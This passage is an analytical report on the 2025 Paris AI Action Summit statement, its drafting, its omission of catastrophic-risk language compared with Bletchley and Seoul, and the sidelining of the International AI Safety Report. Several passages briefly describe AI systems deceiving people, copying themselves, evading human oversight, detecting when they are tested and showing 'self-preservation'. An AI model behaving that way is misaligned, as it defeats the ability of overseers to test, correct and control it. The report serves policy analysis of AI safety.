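| 11 February | The summit ends, with the statement issued but not signed by the United States or Britain |

Several people gave the 30 January draft to the newsletter Transformer, which printed it in full the week before the summit. The draft listed six priorities, including access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. It announced a platform for public interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. On safety, it praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing international cooperation and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It also promised continued work on risks to "information integrity", which covers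 problems such as disinformation. It did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. It also left out thresholds for severe risks, on which ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals to France.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) differs from Transformer's leaked draft only in its numbering, one sentence and a footnote. In the leaked draft, the participants took note of discussions in other international forums, while in the EU's copy they have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, presumably a reference to the working group's review. The footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The Council circulated this copy on 7 February, just after the member states had approved a version with a slightly different title.

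The Council's secretariat wrote in its note of 4 February that the final version reflected the member states' comments. The text changed so little after 30 January that any important changes made in response to those comments must have come earlier. By that date, the drafters had settled on a statement that barely dealt with risk.

The member states did not publicly object. The vote began on 5 February and ended at 19:09 the next day, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a comment, saying it wanted more details about the platform for public interest AI before deciding whether to join. At Bletchley, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had accepted the warning of catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, all six voted to let the Commission endorse a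 text without that warning. Some of them may have asked for stronger wording in January and failed, but none cared enough to record an objection.

### Did Washington remove the risk language?

Zvi claims that the American delegation demanded that the statement leave out serious risks and then refused to sign it anyway. The claim rests on a report in The Times on the first day of the summit. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections but names no source, so her article may not be independent confirmation.

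The draft of 30 January already contained nothing about existential risk, so the drafts do not support the claim that Washington had the risk language removed in the last days before the summit. That draft did cover energy and the UN, and both subjects stayed in the text. The EU's copy of the final statement discusses AI and energy, and in it the signatories reaffirm their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue agreed at the UN. The opening of the statement as issued, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, still refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

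The Times reported after the summit that the United States had also pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about international frameworks, but that wording stayed too. The Americans failed on every point that can be checked against the drafts. It therefore seems unlikely that American pressure explains the outcome on the one subject that the French organisers had been moving away from since the previous summer.

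The text also leaves out more than the reported demands required. Even with the words "existential risk" banned, governments could have mentioned terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or promised further work on thresholds, but the statement does neither. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security, so it evidently did not think Washington's objections ruled that subject out.

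The text itself is evidence against a more plausible version of the claim, that France softened it in advance. French officials had known since November who the next American president would be, and they wanted his government to sign. American diplomats could have made their demands privately well before The Times heard of them. But drafters mainly trying to please the Trump administration would surely have cut the passages on diversity, the environment and the UN first. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, saw the leaked draft and told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

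It is still possible that France gave up the language on extreme risk because it lost nothing by doing so, and kept the rest because it cared about those parts. American pressure would then have mattered a little, by removing any reason to put the subject back in. But the text would have been the same if France had made the decision without considering Washington at all, so the available drafts don't show which explanation is right.

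Earlier drafts might have mentioned extreme risk. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, a newsletter written during the summit, says that the early drafts focused on safety, inclusion and sustainability. If an early version had a substantial passage on safety, somebody removed it before 30 January. But the newsletter was repeating what people in Paris were saying, and "early drafts" may simply mean the leaked one, which uses the word "safety" several times. The Council's note gives the dates of the January drafts but not their wording. The draft of 14 January would be the most useful to see, because the Commission presented it while Joe Biden was still president. If it also said nothing about extreme risk, the Trump administration could have influenced the omission only before taking office, or through French guesses about what it would want.

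## The Paris statement compared with the scientists' requests

The January drafts are missing, but governments endorsed the text that the French presidency issued on 11 February 2025. The Paris statement has about 790 words in six numbered paragraphs, excluding its title, footnotes and list of signatories.

### The six paragraphs

In the two introductory paragraphs, the signatories call the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift" and say they want to narrow digital divides, the gaps between people who can and cannot use digital technology. They say their actions rest on science, policy standards and "solutions", a word they explain only by adding that the focus is on open AI models. They also stress the urgent need to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

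Paragraph 3, which is nearly half of the text, lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better coordinated international governance. It then describes three projects. Nine countries (France, India, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) launched a platform for public interest AI to support work on data, computing power and training, among other things. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These observatories would collect evidence but have no regulatory power.

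In paragraph 4, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on subjects ranging from safety to linguistic diversity. They reaffirm their commitment to two new UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

The issued text omits the "mapping" of AI governance that appeared in the Council of the European Union's copy of 7 February. The signatories only "take notes" of discussions elsewhere.

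The paragraph on safety, paragraph 5, has 69 words, fewer than the passage on the public interest platform. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. In the last paragraph, they look forward to four other international events on AI.

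A RUSI commentary accused the summit of a turn to "boosterism". That description fits the event better than the statement. The signatories raised concerns about inequality, market concentration, energy and working conditions, which a government interested only in selling AI would have had little reason to include. However, the statement leaves out the scientists' concerns, which were different.

### What a word count can show

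The table compares the Paris statement with the Bletchley Declaration. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", and exclude titles.

| Word | Bletchley (about 1,140 words) | Paris (about 790 words) |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 12 | 4 |
| risk | 18 | 1 |
| frontier | 8 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 |
| control | 2 | 0 |
| inclusive | 6 | 4 |
| sustainable | 3 | 5 |

The Bletchley declaration mentions risk eighteen times and the Paris statement once, though the Bletchley text is only about 40 per cent longer. The Paris statement uses "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, once in praise for earlier cooperation, once in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and once in a long list of subjects for global reflection. The one risk it mentions is to information integrity. The Oxford signatories also mentioned misinformation, but as something AI systems were already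 producing, before turning to weapons and loss of control.

Counts like these are weak evidence, though. "Inclusive" occurs more often in the Bletchley Declaration than in the Paris statement, which has the word in its title. Counts also vary between copies of the statement. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada writes out "Sustainable Development Goals" where the French version has only the initials, which adds another "sustainable".

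The Seoul summit shows most clearly why word searches need to be treated with caution. Its ministers described systems that deceive people, copy themselves without approval and evade human oversight, and no other text of the first three summits contains such a concrete account of loss of control. But neither "catastrophic" nor "control" occurs in Seoul's three intergovernmental texts, which the Australian government reprinted, so a search for these two words would put Seoul level with Paris.

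### The twelve requests at three summits

A better test is to look for each of the scientists' twelve requests in the three sets of texts, as the table below does. "Present" means that governments supported the aim or agreed to work on it, and "partial" means the same for a weaker or incomplete version. "Contrary" would mean that they committed to the opposite. The Bletchley column covers only the Declaration. The Seoul column covers the leaders' declaration, its annex and the Ministerial Statement, but leaves out the company commitments because governments did not make them.

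| Request | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge catastrophic risk and loss of control | Present: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Present: "severe risks"; "evade human oversight" | Absent: only "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| 2. Register powerful models | Absent | Absent | Absent: focus on "open AI models" |
| 3. Require independent audits | Partial: "safety testing" and "evaluations" | Present: "credible external evaluations" | Absent: "audit" only as a subject for projects |
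| 4. Set red lines, with shutdown | Absent | Partial: "thresholds" for severe risks | Absent: "note the voluntary commitments" |
| 5. Make developers prove safety | Partial: "particularly strong responsibility" | Partial: "particular responsibility of developers" | Absent |
| 6. Report incidents and plan for emergencies | Absent | Partial: "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | Absent |
| 7. Create an international coordinating body | Partial: "network of scientific research" | Partial: "international network among key partners" | Partial: "Global Dialogue on AI governance" |
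| 8. Tie market access to safety | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 9. Spend a large share of research money on safety | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 10. Fund research into verification | Partial: "tools for safety testing" | Partial: "joint creation of evaluations" | Absent |
| 11. Fund safety institutes and continue the summits | Partial: "meeting again in 2024" | Present: "create or expand AI safety institutes" | Partial: events "to follow up on our commitments" |
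| 12. Share the benefits of AI | Present: "for good and for all" | Present: "shared equitably" | Present: "assist developing countries" |

Governments met seven of the requests at least in part at Bletchley, nine in Seoul and three in Paris. Some of this is due to timing. The scientists first asked for verification research and for conditions on market access after Bletchley, so any overlap between the Bletchley text and those requests can't have been a response to them. France did not drop registration, market access or the research target, since the earlier summits' texts did not include them either.

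The change from Seoul to Paris is still large. The Paris statement leaves out six requests that governments had at least partly met nine months earlier, in May 2024: the warning itself, audits, red lines, the burden of proof on developers, incident reporting and verification.

Some of the marks are debatable, perhaps most of all the Paris statement's mark for audits. The public interest platform is to support projects in several areas, one of which is "audit", and auditors might well use the results. But the signatories did not suggest that anybody should audit the developer of a powerful model. The statement never uses the words "developer" or "company", so it identifies nobody who could bear a burden of proof.

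"Partial" is a generous rating for the eleventh request. In Venice, the scientists asked states to "continue to convene summits and support other global governance efforts", according to the IDAIS text. The last paragraph of the Paris statement lists four events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, which count as other governance efforts. Governments at both Bletchley and Seoul had mentioned another summit in their own series, but the Paris signatories did not, although one took place in New Delhi a year later. The signatories also did not mention the AI safety institutes, which the scientists in Venice had asked states to fund properly.

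### Sharing the benefits

The Paris statement clearly meets the twelfth request, and in more practical detail than the earlier summits did, because nine countries had started a platform for the purpose. It includes no sum of money. The French national commission had been more ambitious. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot wanted the summit to launch a €500 million fund for public interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism that would help pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The statement doesn't mention either proposal by name.

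The scientists had also meant something different by sharing. In Beijing they had tied it to enforcing the red lines, so that countries would gain access to AI while the most dangerous technologies did not spread (full wording at IDAIS). Poorer countries would accept limits in exchange for that access. The Paris signatories offered the benefits without limits. A developing country might reasonably prefer that, especially if it had no prospect of building a dangerous model itself. But the one request that Paris fully met was then no longer connected with safety.

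### Open models and registration

The Paris signatories promoted open AI models, whereas the Oxford signatories wanted mandatory registration of powerful models. The version of the Oxford statement published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI specifies that this includes "open-source copies and derivatives".

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model shows how they would conflict in practice. The Chinese company released R1 under a permissive open-source licence on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and later signed the Paris statement, began work almost immediately on a fully open version, according to OpenUK's *AI Action Summit AI Openness Report*. If R1 had been above the Oxford capability threshold, DeepSeek would have had to register the model and Hugging Face its derivative. Everyone who ran a copy would also have had to register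 it, because the Oxford rule covered use as well as creation and sale. A company that keeps its model on its own servers knows who its customers are, but the developer of an open model may not know who has downloaded it, which would leave a government without a list of users to start from.

The conflict over open models is smaller than it looks, because the Oxford signatories did not ask for a ban. A government could promote open models in general and still require registration of the few that are powerful enough to be dangerous. The Paris wording allows this, since the models must be "in compliance with countries frameworks". It is also unclear what the signatories meant by "open". OpenUK describes a continuing dispute over the term, in which critics of an October 2024 definition objected to its rules on disclosing training data. Another group launched a definition of "open weights" at the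 summit.

Open models serve some of the scientists' aims. Outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and they give poorer countries cheap access to AI. When a capable model is free to download, anyone who wants both registration and broadly shared benefits has to decide which matters more. The Beijing participants gave a partial answer when they said governments should have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

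The Paris text differs most from the scientists' approach in making no such exception for dangerous models. Even so, "contrary" would be too strong a label in the table. Governments that encourage open models have not ruled out registering them, though they have made registration harder.

### The UN bodies

In Oxford, the scientists asked for "an international coordination process for advanced AI" to prevent the worst outcomes. A UN dialogue could become such a process. In Venice, they asked for a stricter arrangement, a body that would hold states to minimum safety measures and might later set verification standards and penalise states that did not comply. Nothing in the Paris statement's description of the Global Dialogue or the scientific panel resembles such a body.

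The panel might still be useful for safety. Belfield expected the UN to take over some of the responsibility for a regular scientific report on AI, modelled on those of its climate panel. Governments that do not trust a British or American assessment may accept one from a body they all belong to. But the Paris signatories gave neither institution a task connected with severe risks, and they were only reaffirming an earlier decision.

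Bletchley, Seoul and Paris are all rated "partial" on this request, but Bletchley and Seoul came closer to meeting it. Governments at Bletchley supported a network for research on frontier AI safety, and the Seoul network was meant to advance the science of AI safety. Both networks were informal and had no powers, but they focused on the right subject. The Paris signatories also wanted to align existing efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". A government could cite that line against creating the separate safety body that the scientists had in mind.

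### The missing thresholds

The missing thresholds are the easiest omission to trace because ministers had set a date for them. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the French summit. They also outlined how to assess a model's risks, using criteria that could include its capabilities and tendencies, the strength of its safeguards, its foreseeable uses and misuses, and the larger system it was part of.

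The Paris statement contains no such proposals and no promise of further work on them. The signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits. Leaders used the same verb for the companies' commitments in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), but ministers in Seoul added a plan of their own the next day.

The gap matters because the company promises and the government plan were meant to work together. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) requires each company to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" that bind the company's home government. An agreement among governments on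 severe risks would have given all the companies the same reference point. Without one, two companies could get identical results from a test of their models' skill in biology, and one might stop while the other released its model, without either breaking its promise.

The UK government added more organisations to its official list of companies in the arrangement on 7 February 2025, four days before the Paris statement came out.

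Governments technically broke no promise, because ministers had stated only a plan and an ambition, and proposals "for consideration in advance of" a summit need not appear in its final text. But British ministers had encouraged people to expect more. In the UK government press release from Seoul, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said, "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe." Belfield also saw state-defined thresholds, and agreed responses to them, as a key next step for the summit series.

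The Paris statement could have kept the plan by including one sentence about it. Ministers from 27 countries had signed the plan, and 21 of those countries are on the first list of Paris signatories, so most of its supporters accepted a text that omitted it.

Transformer wrote that the leaked draft "fails to build on any of the commitments made at previous summits". That is nearly right. The Paris signatories dropped the commitments on frontier AI, but they promised to continue work on two subjects from Bletchley, where governments had been concerned about disinformation and had encouraged developers to be transparent.

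### Could a text for so many countries have gone further?

The best defence of the Paris statement is that it had to suit a much larger and more varied group. The French expected more than 90 countries, about three times as many as at either earlier summit, according to Velasco and colleagues. Many of the newcomers develop no frontier models and need computing power and training more than an audit regime. Velasco and colleagues considered an informal group of the most advanced AI nations because it could make decisions more efficiently. On this view, nobody should expect a text for most of the world to contain safety cases and early-warning thresholds.

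This argument is persuasive for the more technical requests. A general statement is a poor place to define a safety case, and neither Bletchley nor Seoul did so. But the first request was not technical. In the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, the sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" has 22 words, and any minister can understand it. The same document also has passages on health, education, the digital divide and help for developing countries, so governments had already combined the two agendas. They made it easy to sign by adding "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times and by allowing for "national circumstances".

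The list of signatories is also less varied than the defence implies. The first version has 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, and at least 45 of them had accepted stronger language before, directly or through the EU. Twenty-two agreed to the Declaration at Bletchley, and New Zealand joined it later. Another 21 belong to the European Union, which agreed to it as a body. Mexico had signed the Ministerial Statement in Seoul. Governments can change their minds, and an EU signature is not quite the same as a national one. The other twelve countries have no connection to either text: Armenia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Some of them may have objected to a warning about catastrophic harm, but there is no evidence that any did.

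If a few countries had objected to the stronger language, France could have put it in a separate text, as the UK did at Bletchley when it published a statement on safety testing alongside the Declaration. France did something similar with the public interest platform, which nine countries founded and the others only endorsed in the joint statement. Nine willing governments could have continued the work on thresholds in the same way.

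Some people who liked the outcome did not see the omission of risk language as a concession to a large audience. An article carried by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called the statement modest but welcomed the summit as "an important shift in how the world approaches AI". One of its headings is about the end of Bletchley's focus on risk. If that shift was the achievement, the risk language was missing mainly because the organisers wanted a different subject, rather than because of the number of guests.

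China, an important signatory, returned at the larger Paris summit after staying out of the Seoul texts, as Ritchie and colleagues note, but the United States and Britain did not sign. The scientists had badly wanted China and the West to agree on AI safety. In Venice they asked states to cooperate on it, separately from their competition to build the most capable systems. The statement China signed in Paris was about digital divides and energy, and it fell short of that request.

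The Paris statement could probably have repeated the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm without losing China's support, because the Chinese government had already accepted it. Including thresholds was riskier, because China had not signed the only summit text that contained them. France may therefore have had to choose between Chinese support and the more specific Seoul agenda. China and 21 of the countries behind the Seoul plan signed the final statement, which does not mention weapons, loss of control or the testing of frontier models.

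## The International AI Safety Report and its absence from the statement

Governments had planned work on thresholds and commissioned a scientific assessment of AI risks for discussion in Paris. The scientists delivered their assessment, the International AI Safety Report, on time on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. The thresholds were still missing at the opening. The report's absence from the Paris statement is harder to explain than the absence of thresholds, because governments would only have had to name an existing document.

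### Who wrote the Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributing experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. France chose Guillaume Avrin of its national office for AI coordination, China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States chose Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Other researchers wrote the text or served as senior advisers. The UK government's press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025) is therefore not quite right to describe 100 experts put forward by governments and international organisations, which nominated only the 33 panel members.

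The Report had close ties to the dialogues. Bengio, its chair, was one of their four conveners, and the other three, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, as was Geoffrey Hinton. A government that distrusted the dialogues might have suspected that the Report was in effect their fourth joint statement, with official backing. But the contributors also included the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu AI and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed the text.

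Unlike the dialogues, the International AI Safety Report recommended no policies. The experts who wrote it had full control over its content, and a disclaimer says that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The Paris signatories could therefore have welcomed the Report in their statement without accepting any of its findings or promising to act on them.

### What the experts found

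The Report covers general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It deals with risks and ways to manage them, and deliberately leaves out most of the benefits. It sorts thirteen risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from the abilities of any one model. The table summarises the findings and shows which subjects also appear in the Paris statement.

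| Group | Risk | Finding | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Many reported cases, but no reliable statistics | Absent |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Persuasive content is easier to produce; limited evidence on its effects | Present: "information integrity" |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | AI can do simple and moderately complex tasks; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | Absent |
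| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | AI can give some guidance on known weapons; making them still takes expertise and resources | Absent |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers | Known cases of harm, of unclear extent | Only a general aim: "trustworthy" |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Frequent, with no complete remedy | Only a general aim: "gender equality" |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Beyond the systems of the time; experts disagree about the next several years | Absent |
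| Systemic | Job losses | Potentially many, though new jobs may offset them | Present: observatories on work |
| Systemic | Global research divide | A few Western countries and China do most of the research | Present: help for developing countries |
| Systemic | Market concentration | A few companies dominate, so one fault could spread widely | Present: "avoiding market concentration" |
| Systemic | Environmental damage | AI uses rapidly growing amounts of energy, water and raw materials | Present: energy observatory |
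| Systemic | Loss of privacy | Leaks are possible; no evidence of widespread violations | Absent |
| Systemic | Copyright infringement | Legal uncertainty leads companies to disclose less about their data | Present in a list: "intellectual property" |

The Paris signatories took up five of the six systemic risks, so they could have cited the Report to support their own programme on energy, jobs, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries. They left out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the subjects that had most worried the scientists in the dialogues.

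On biological weapons, the experts reported new tests in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans than human experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The experts added that building such a weapon would still take considerable resources, and that they could not fully assess the danger because much of the relevant research is classified. On cyberattacks, they described systems that could find and exploit some software weaknesses on their own. One system, with human help, had found a previously unknown weakness in widely used software.

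Loss of control was the most disputed subject. The International AI Safety Report called it a hypothetical future scenario and found broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable of it. Opinions about the next several years varied greatly. Some researchers considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. AI had made "modest" progress in abilities that loss of control would probably require, including programming, hacking and evading human oversight.

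Anne Bouverot could have cited the agreement about existing systems to support her remark that there was no evidence of this risk "today". But the Report's key findings also list loss of control among the risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging". The experts described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for firm proof may be unprepared if capabilities improve suddenly.

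Early-warning systems may make the dilemma less severe, according to the Report. Some add safeguards only when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both resemble the Venice proposals. The experts recommended neither, but they found broad consensus among researchers that knowing which risk thresholds should trigger action would help. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work on that question before they met in France.

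The Report was slightly out of date when it appeared. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards the American developer OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed the risks, though nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform in the real world.

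### From the foreword to the "back room"

The French government publicly supported the Report at first. Clara Chappaz, its minister for AI, wrote a foreword with the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle. They called the Report a foundation for "important discussions" at the summit and added the slogan "safety brings trust!" In the UK government's press release, Chappaz praised Bengio's team and said their work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest". Two days later the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, listed the Report among the summit's expected results.

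Bengio presented the report in Paris at least twice. On 6 February he spoke at the École normale supérieure as scientists gathered for the start of the summit week. Hürriyet Daily News and Free Malaysia Today covered the event under the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Bengio said proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was steadily appearing. He feared that, in the longer term, people could lose control of AI systems with "their own will to survive".

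He also went well beyond the Report, calling for stricter international regulation and saying his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. The Report proposes no regulation, and its contributors disagreed about how soon serious harm might come. Officials who already disliked talk of human extinction may have found it hard to separate the Report from its chair.

Bengio gave his second presentation on 11 February, the day of the leaders' meeting, at a law firm. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique organised the event with Microsoft and Impact AI. Renaissance Numérique's programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, listed his talk from 5.45 to 5.55 pm. According to Van de Blankevoort's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), he told the audience that the Report "doesn't make any recommendations" and that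 some AI systems already had a sense of "self-preservation".

The panellists who followed him came from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI safety institute and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil society groups. They agreed that the most pressing problem in AI safety was the lack of a global scientific consensus about the risks. Governments had commissioned the Report to help build that consensus.

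Two critics of the summit wrote that discussion of the Report ended up in a "back room". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used the phrase in his commentary for RUSI. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the Report was "quite literally" pushed into a back room and relegated to a side event, while company executives took centre stage. Neither critic names the session, so they may have meant the law firm's event, a smaller room at the Grand Palais or something else. One may also have taken the phrase from the other. The Report evidently had no prominent place at the summit, but it is unclear who decided that.

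Neither the French press kit nor the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions the Report, but both list days and themes rather than individual sessions, so organisers could have scheduled a presentation that appears in neither. Safety did get some attention in the main building, where a contributor to the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* took part in a panel on trust, AI governance and industry commitments.

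The press kit refers to the Report indirectly. The organisers divided their approach to safety into science, solutions and standards. They credited Bletchley with starting work on the science, which they described as "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence", and almost certainly meant the process that produced the Report. They then wrote that "the time has come" to develop technical solutions and common standards. They seem to have regarded the science as already under way, so that the summit could move on from it. The Paris signatories used the same three headings in the statement's first paragraph but left out the explanation, so readers of the statement would not connect "science" with Bletchley.

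### What the statement names instead

The full text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, contains neither the Report's title nor Bengio's name. The New Zealand academic Knott pointed out the omission in a set of slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*. Paragraph 5 would have been the obvious place for the Report, since it praises the earlier summits and mentions the voluntary commitments that companies "launched there". Governments had launched the Report at one of those summits, Bletchley.

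The signatories refer to an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI", a planned UN body that did not yet exist. A quick reader could mistake this for a reference to the Report and miss the Report's absence, because the Report has an international panel of its own and a similar subtitle, "The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI".

Of the 30 countries that had nominated an expert for the Report, 24 signed the statement. The other six were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. The French presidency's list of signatories also includes the UN, the OECD, the European Commission and Inria, the French research institute for computing. An Inria researcher had been a senior adviser to the Report.

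### Why the drafters may have left it out

The drafters probably had time to mention the Report. It came out on 29 January, one day before the date on the leaked draft, which may have been too late for that draft. But the Council of the European Union received the final statement on 4 February, six days after the Report's publication. The drafters could also have mentioned the Report before it was finished, as they did with a summit in Kigali that had not yet taken place. The interim edition had been out since May 2024, and Chappaz had co-written the foreword, so her office knew about the Report before 29 January.

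An oversight is a little more plausible. The statement shows signs of haste, such as a duplicate entry for Estonia and a promise to "take notes" of other discussions, presumably meaning "take note". But officials from the EU's member states discussed drafts at three meetings in January and could send written comments, and Transformer published a draft several days before the summit. With so many signatories involved in the Report, somebody probably noticed that it was missing, and perhaps several people did but didn't think it was worth reopening the text.

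France also had a positive reason to prefer the UN panel. In the press kit, the organisers complained that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. They promised to help carry out the UN's plans. The working group led by Singh and Verdier made its unpublished review available to the officials implementing the UN's Global Digital Compact.

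The Report, by contrast, had only a temporary secretariat, which the UK government had agreed to provide "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The government expected talks at the UN to inform that choice. Governments that wanted the UN to take over may have been reluctant to endorse a project run from London, especially in a statement about "avoiding duplication". That would explain why the statement mentions the UN panel. It explains the Report's absence less well, since the drafters could have recommended the Report to the new panel as a starting point in the same sentence.

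Most likely, the organisers disliked the Report's emphasis on risk. In the podcast quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, Bouverot had objected that "safety" tends to focus on risks, which the Report does by design. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, published on a UN programme's website, called the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's "more pragmatic approach to safety", which "looked to tools not rules". This is unfair, since the Report proposes no rules. AI for Good's account also repeated a former Chinese ambassador's joke that the Report was too long to read. Still, people sympathetic to the summit evidently saw the Report as part of a different project.

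This explanation also fits the rest of the statement, which omits everything else specific to frontier AI. The main evidence against it is Chappaz's praise, but Bouverot and five other envoys, not Chappaz, coordinated the preparations. The Report supported much of the French agenda, but naming it would also have drawn attention to weapons and loss of control. The preference for a UN body probably made the omission easier, because an organiser who found the Report unhelpful and expected the UN to replace it had no reason to add it unless another government insisted.

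### Silence and rejection

Wildeford writes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss" the Report. "Dismiss" may fairly describe how the organisers treated the Report at the summit, but it is too strong for the statement. The signatories did not dispute any finding or criticise the experts, and they called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety. A government that rejected the Report could have withdrawn its expert or opposed another edition, but France had publicly asked for the work to continue less than two weeks before the summit.

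The omission still mattered because the experts had left governments to decide how to act on their findings. The Paris signatories drew no conclusions about weapons or loss of control. They also did not ask for another edition or say who should run the project from then on. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote for RUSI that the summit had "sidelined" the scientists, which is more accurate than saying governments rejected their work.

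### The 2026 edition and the UN panel

The Report continued without an endorsement from the Paris summit. Bengio's team published an update in October 2025, arguing that AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up. The second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Twenty-nine countries nominated members of its advisory panel, one fewer than in 2025.

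The new edition contains stronger evidence on loss of control. In an interview with Transformer before its release, Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise its circumstances. Models increasingly detect when people are studying them, which makes safety tests before release less reliable. The scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line against deception for much the same reason. Bengio also pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Those attacks were misuse rather than loss of control, but he thought they showed that AI's usefulness to hackers was growing faster than anyone's ability to detect and block it.

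The UN panel named in the Paris statement was set up in 2025 and released its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, he co-chaired that report with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. If the drafters in Paris had hoped for an assessment less closely associated with Bengio than the Report was, the UN panel did not provide one.

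## How scientists, developers and governments responded

The first responses came before the summit opened, when Transformer published the draft statement of 30 January. The final text barely differs from that draft, so comments on either version apply to both. Many people who spoke in Paris discussed the summit as a whole and never mentioned the statement, so their remarks are weaker evidence of what they thought of it.

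### Scientists and safety campaigners

Stuart Russell, a convener of the dialogues, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. Around the same time, he told Fichou (2025, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*) that AI systems must come with cast-iron guarantees against mass harm to people. This is close to the Oxford signatories' demand that developers prove their systems safe.

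Russell also co-directs the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in the days before the summit. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers and others. The call probably came too late to affect the statement, because the EU's member states finished voting on the text on 6 February. Russell was no less critical at the New Delhi summit a year later. In Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with human survival.

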